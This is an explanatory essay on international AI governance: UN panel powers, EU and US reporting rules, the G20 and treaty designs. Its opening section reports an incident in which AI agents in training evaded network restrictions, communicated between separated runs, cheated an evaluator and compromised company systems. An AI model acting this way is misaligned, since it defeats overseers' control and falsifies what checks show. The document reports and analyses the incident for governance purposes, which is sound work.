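Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel published this brief on the incident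 on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York.

The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, on wider research and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It did not investigate the incident itself. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had worked at OpenAI for six days, according to a summary reproduced by Pacifici (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that the review was meant to be brief and answer specific questions, so it was not a full inquiry into root causes. The UN's account of the incident is therefore limited by what the two companies chose to share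 and what three outside researchers could check in six days.

#### Whether the panel was judging

Three statements about the incident show how fact-finding can turn into judgment:

| Statement | Kind of statement | Did the panel make it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Fact | Yes |
| Someone neglected basic security precautions | A fact measured against a standard of good practice | Yes |
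| OpenAI broke a legal duty and owes compensation | Judgment | No |

The second statement is the difficult one. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The sentence does not identify who overlooked them, which is almost exactly what a court hearing a negligence claim would ask. The OPCW's power to name attackers raised a similar problem.

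The panel still seems to have informed rather than judged. It made no finding about any law, and it presented methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. But it came close enough to judging that a company in OpenAI's position could fairly expect some protection. The founding resolution gives a named company no right to see a draft or attach a reply, and it sets no standard of evidence for publishing a criticism. A panel needs such rules once it studies individual incidents rather than surveying a whole field.

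Some critics think the panel did too little to judge OpenAI's conduct. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief shifts blame from OpenAI to its models, with phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory [a piece of software] to fail". In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the agents' design, because developers gave the agents a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly. The critics want more attention to ordinary corporate liability and less to loss of control.

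They are right that the choice of cause affects who pays. Governments will tend to fund research if the main problem is that current training methods produce agents with unwanted goals, and to fine the company if it is careless security. But the panel did mention both causes, although it called the training problem the graver one. It also discussed civil liability as an established way to make those responsible pay, while noting that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI. It could hardly demand lawsuits, because its reports are not allowed to be prescriptive.

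More pointed findings could also make companies less open. METR's researchers could work inside OpenAI only because the company let them in, and a company that expects its answers to appear in a lawsuit may not let anyone in. OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent in this case, because Hugging Face knew about the breach and disclosed it separately. An incident that never leaves one company's network is a harder case, and nothing in the panel's first year shows whether anyone would tell the panel about one.

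### Who could give the findings force

Ignoring the panel's findings would have serious consequences only if another institution relied on them. The institutions that might rely on them differ greatly in what they could do.

The EU has the most direct legal route. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act also gives the EU a scientific panel of its own, which can formally alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing risks across the Union. A UN finding could therefore take effect like this:

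1. The UN panel reports that a certain training method makes agents likely to break out of test environments.
2. The EU's panel cites that evidence in an alert about a model trained in the same way.
3. The Commission demands documents from the developer, tests the model, and orders changes if it finds a serious risk.
4. If the developer does not cooperate, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

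The UN panel would not have ordered anything, and the Commission would have had to reach its own conclusion at the third step. Advice about deadlines could be handled the same way. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could support shortening this to 72 hours without amending the Act. It is less clear whether these duties cover a model that a company is still testing privately, as OpenAI was in the summer of 2026.

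National and state legislatures can act without waiting for the UN. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A reluctant developer can therefore delay reporting by taking its time to decide, the same weakness found in WHO's outbreak rules. California's law generally allows 15 days. A UN finding about how fast failures spread would give lawmakers elsewhere a reason to copy New York rather than California, but would not oblige them to do so.

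Action by the Security Council is a more distant possibility. The panel suggested in its press release that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", which is close to the language of the Charter's chapter on threats to the peace. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, attended a Council meeting on AI two days after the brief appeared. If the Council ever wanted to impose an incident-reporting rule, it could cite the brief as evidence of a threat, but the United States, which objected to the panel's existence, could veto the resolution.

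#### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20 brings together the governments of the largest economies, including the United States, China and the EU. It has no treaty, works by consensus and cannot bind its members. But a commitment made there would include the United States and China, the two governments that matter most to AI development.

In September 2026, G20 ministers met at Chapel Hill in North Carolina under the American presidency. They called on members in their statement to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, though they left room for members to take part in talks abroad. They repeated the wording in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a list of policies for speeding up research, commercial use and adoption. Neither document mentions the UN panel, incident reporting or loss of control. The ministers preferred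 to apply existing regulation and to write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants something different. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

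The two texts conflict less than their tone suggests. A government could promise in Manchester to require incident reports, then write the law and choose the penalties itself, and still keep its sovereignty in every sense that the Carolina wording protects. Independent checks would be more contentious. A British laboratory can test an American model without difficulty if the company agrees, but giving a foreign inspector a right of entry would require a treaty. So the Compact could probably include the 72-hour rule as a political promise, but not as a duty that other members could enforce.

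Getting American agreement even to that will be difficult. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. The panel's figures support this, since a compact without those two countries would omit about 90% of the computing capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, though its members could still set conditions for selling AI services in their own markets. China voted for the UN panel, but its delegate wanted the panel to put help for developing countries first. President Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", although Burnham notes that he has acknowledged some of the risks.

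Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested in March that rapid progress might become possible only after a crisis. The Hugging Face breach was evidently too small to prompt it, since METR's account of the breach was public by the end of August and the G20's ministers still adopted their sovereignty wording in September.

### Designs with more power

A modest addition would be to collect data on what is happening in each country. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* compares how UN bodies do this for other dangers. In one arrangement, national authorities assess their own risks and report to the UN, which combines the results and asks follow-up questions. In another, the UN assesses countries itself, as it does for famine, and a score above a set threshold can trigger outside help. With either arrangement,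 an observatory could publish which countries receive incident reports and how quickly. The first depends on governments reporting honestly, and the second needs far more money and staff than the panel has.

Other designs go well beyond information. They divide the work as follows:

| Design | Who finds facts | Who judges | Who enforces | What states must consent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UN panel today | Forty experts, from published evidence | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing beyond UN membership |
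| Inspection agency on the nuclear model | International inspectors | A board of governments | The Security Council, plus loss of membership rights | Inspectors on their territory and majority votes on compliance |
| Certification of national regulators | International auditors; national regulators for each company | The certifying body, about countries; national regulators, about companies | Member states, through limits on trade | For members, audits and a duty to apply the trade limits; for outsiders, nothing |
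| Treaty capping AI training | A technical body that tracks chips | The members' joint institutions, and sometimes each member for itself | Members, through sanctions and in the last resort force | For members, caps, monitoring and limits on research; outsiders face the measures without consenting |

#### An inspection agency

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Guterres welcomed the idea the next month but said that only member states could create such an agency. The UN's advisory body on AI considered the idea in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend creating an agency for the time being.

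Under the 72-hour rule, inspectors could compare a developer's internal logs with the reports its government had filed. That would raise the chance of discovering a hidden incident, something no information body can do. Judgment and penalties would then follow the IAEA's procedure.

The nuclear comparison fails in two ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. AI chips are easier to track, but counting them does not show what went wrong on them. The political difference may matter more, because under the NPT the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections that other members do. If an AI agency gave the same exemption to the countries with the leading developers, it would miss most of the dangerous work. The agency would be worth having only if the United States and China accepted more intrusion than the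 NPT requires of them, and each could still veto penalties against itself.

#### Certification backed by trade limits

Robert Trager, who helped write the 2025 proposal for the UN panel, had earlier led a more ambitious plan. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. It would work much as aviation ratings do:

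1. Member states agree minimum standards for the regulation of AI.
2. The organisation audits each country's regulator and certifies those that meet the standards.
3. Members pass laws that ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries the inputs for AI, such as advanced chips.

If a developer waited three weeks to report an incident, its national regulator would investigate and decide on a fine. The organisation would check only whether the country had a reporting law and a regulator able to enforce it. A government that repeatedly let its developers go unpunished could lose its certificate, and its exporters would then lose customers.

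This scheme intrudes less on a country's sovereignty than inspections of AI laboratories do. Auditors visit government offices, national officials keep their authority over companies, and states outside the scheme face only the limits that other countries place on their own trade with them. A member would still have to let outsiders judge its regulator, and it would have to apply trade limits even against a friendly country.

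The practical problems are larger. So many products now involve AI in their design or manufacture that the import ban would cover most trade unless it were defined narrowly, and exporters would fight over the definition. Customs officers also cannot stop an AI service that arrives over the internet, so governments would have to act against payments or cloud providers instead. WTO members that lost exports might sue, and the result is hard to predict. Above all, the scheme depends on who joins. If the United States stayed out, members would have to either ban American AI products or admit that the certificate did not matter.

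#### Treaties that cap AI training

Some drafts would restrict AI development. A conditional treaty proposed in 2024 by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, would have members stop the riskiest training once government AI safety institutes judged that loss of control was near. The institutes would both find the facts and effectively make the judgment, and each government would enforce it on its own companies. Members would consent in advance to a halt at an unknown date and to checks on one another's compliance.

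*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, goes further. Its draft agreement envisages a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a level leading models passed years ago, and monitor training above 10²². Owners of more than 16 advanced chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at monitored sites. The draft also prohibits some research, because better methods could make a small amount of computing power dangerous.

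As in the Wimbledon case, the legal basis for members is that a state may bind itself, even on a subject this important. Their consent would have to be unusually broad, since it would cover what scientists may study as well as what companies may build. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The draft conflicts with the Charter in how it treats outsiders. It allows members to take "protective actions" against a state that they credibly believe is building superintelligence. These could escalate from milder measures, such as trade restrictions, to cyberattacks on data centres or military strikes. The argument for this is that one holdout could endanger everyone, as in the example of the careless laboratory, and that waiting for proof might be fatal. But the Charter bans the use of force against another state except in self-defence against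 an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in the usual sense. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so an agreement between members would not make bombing an outsider's data centre lawful.
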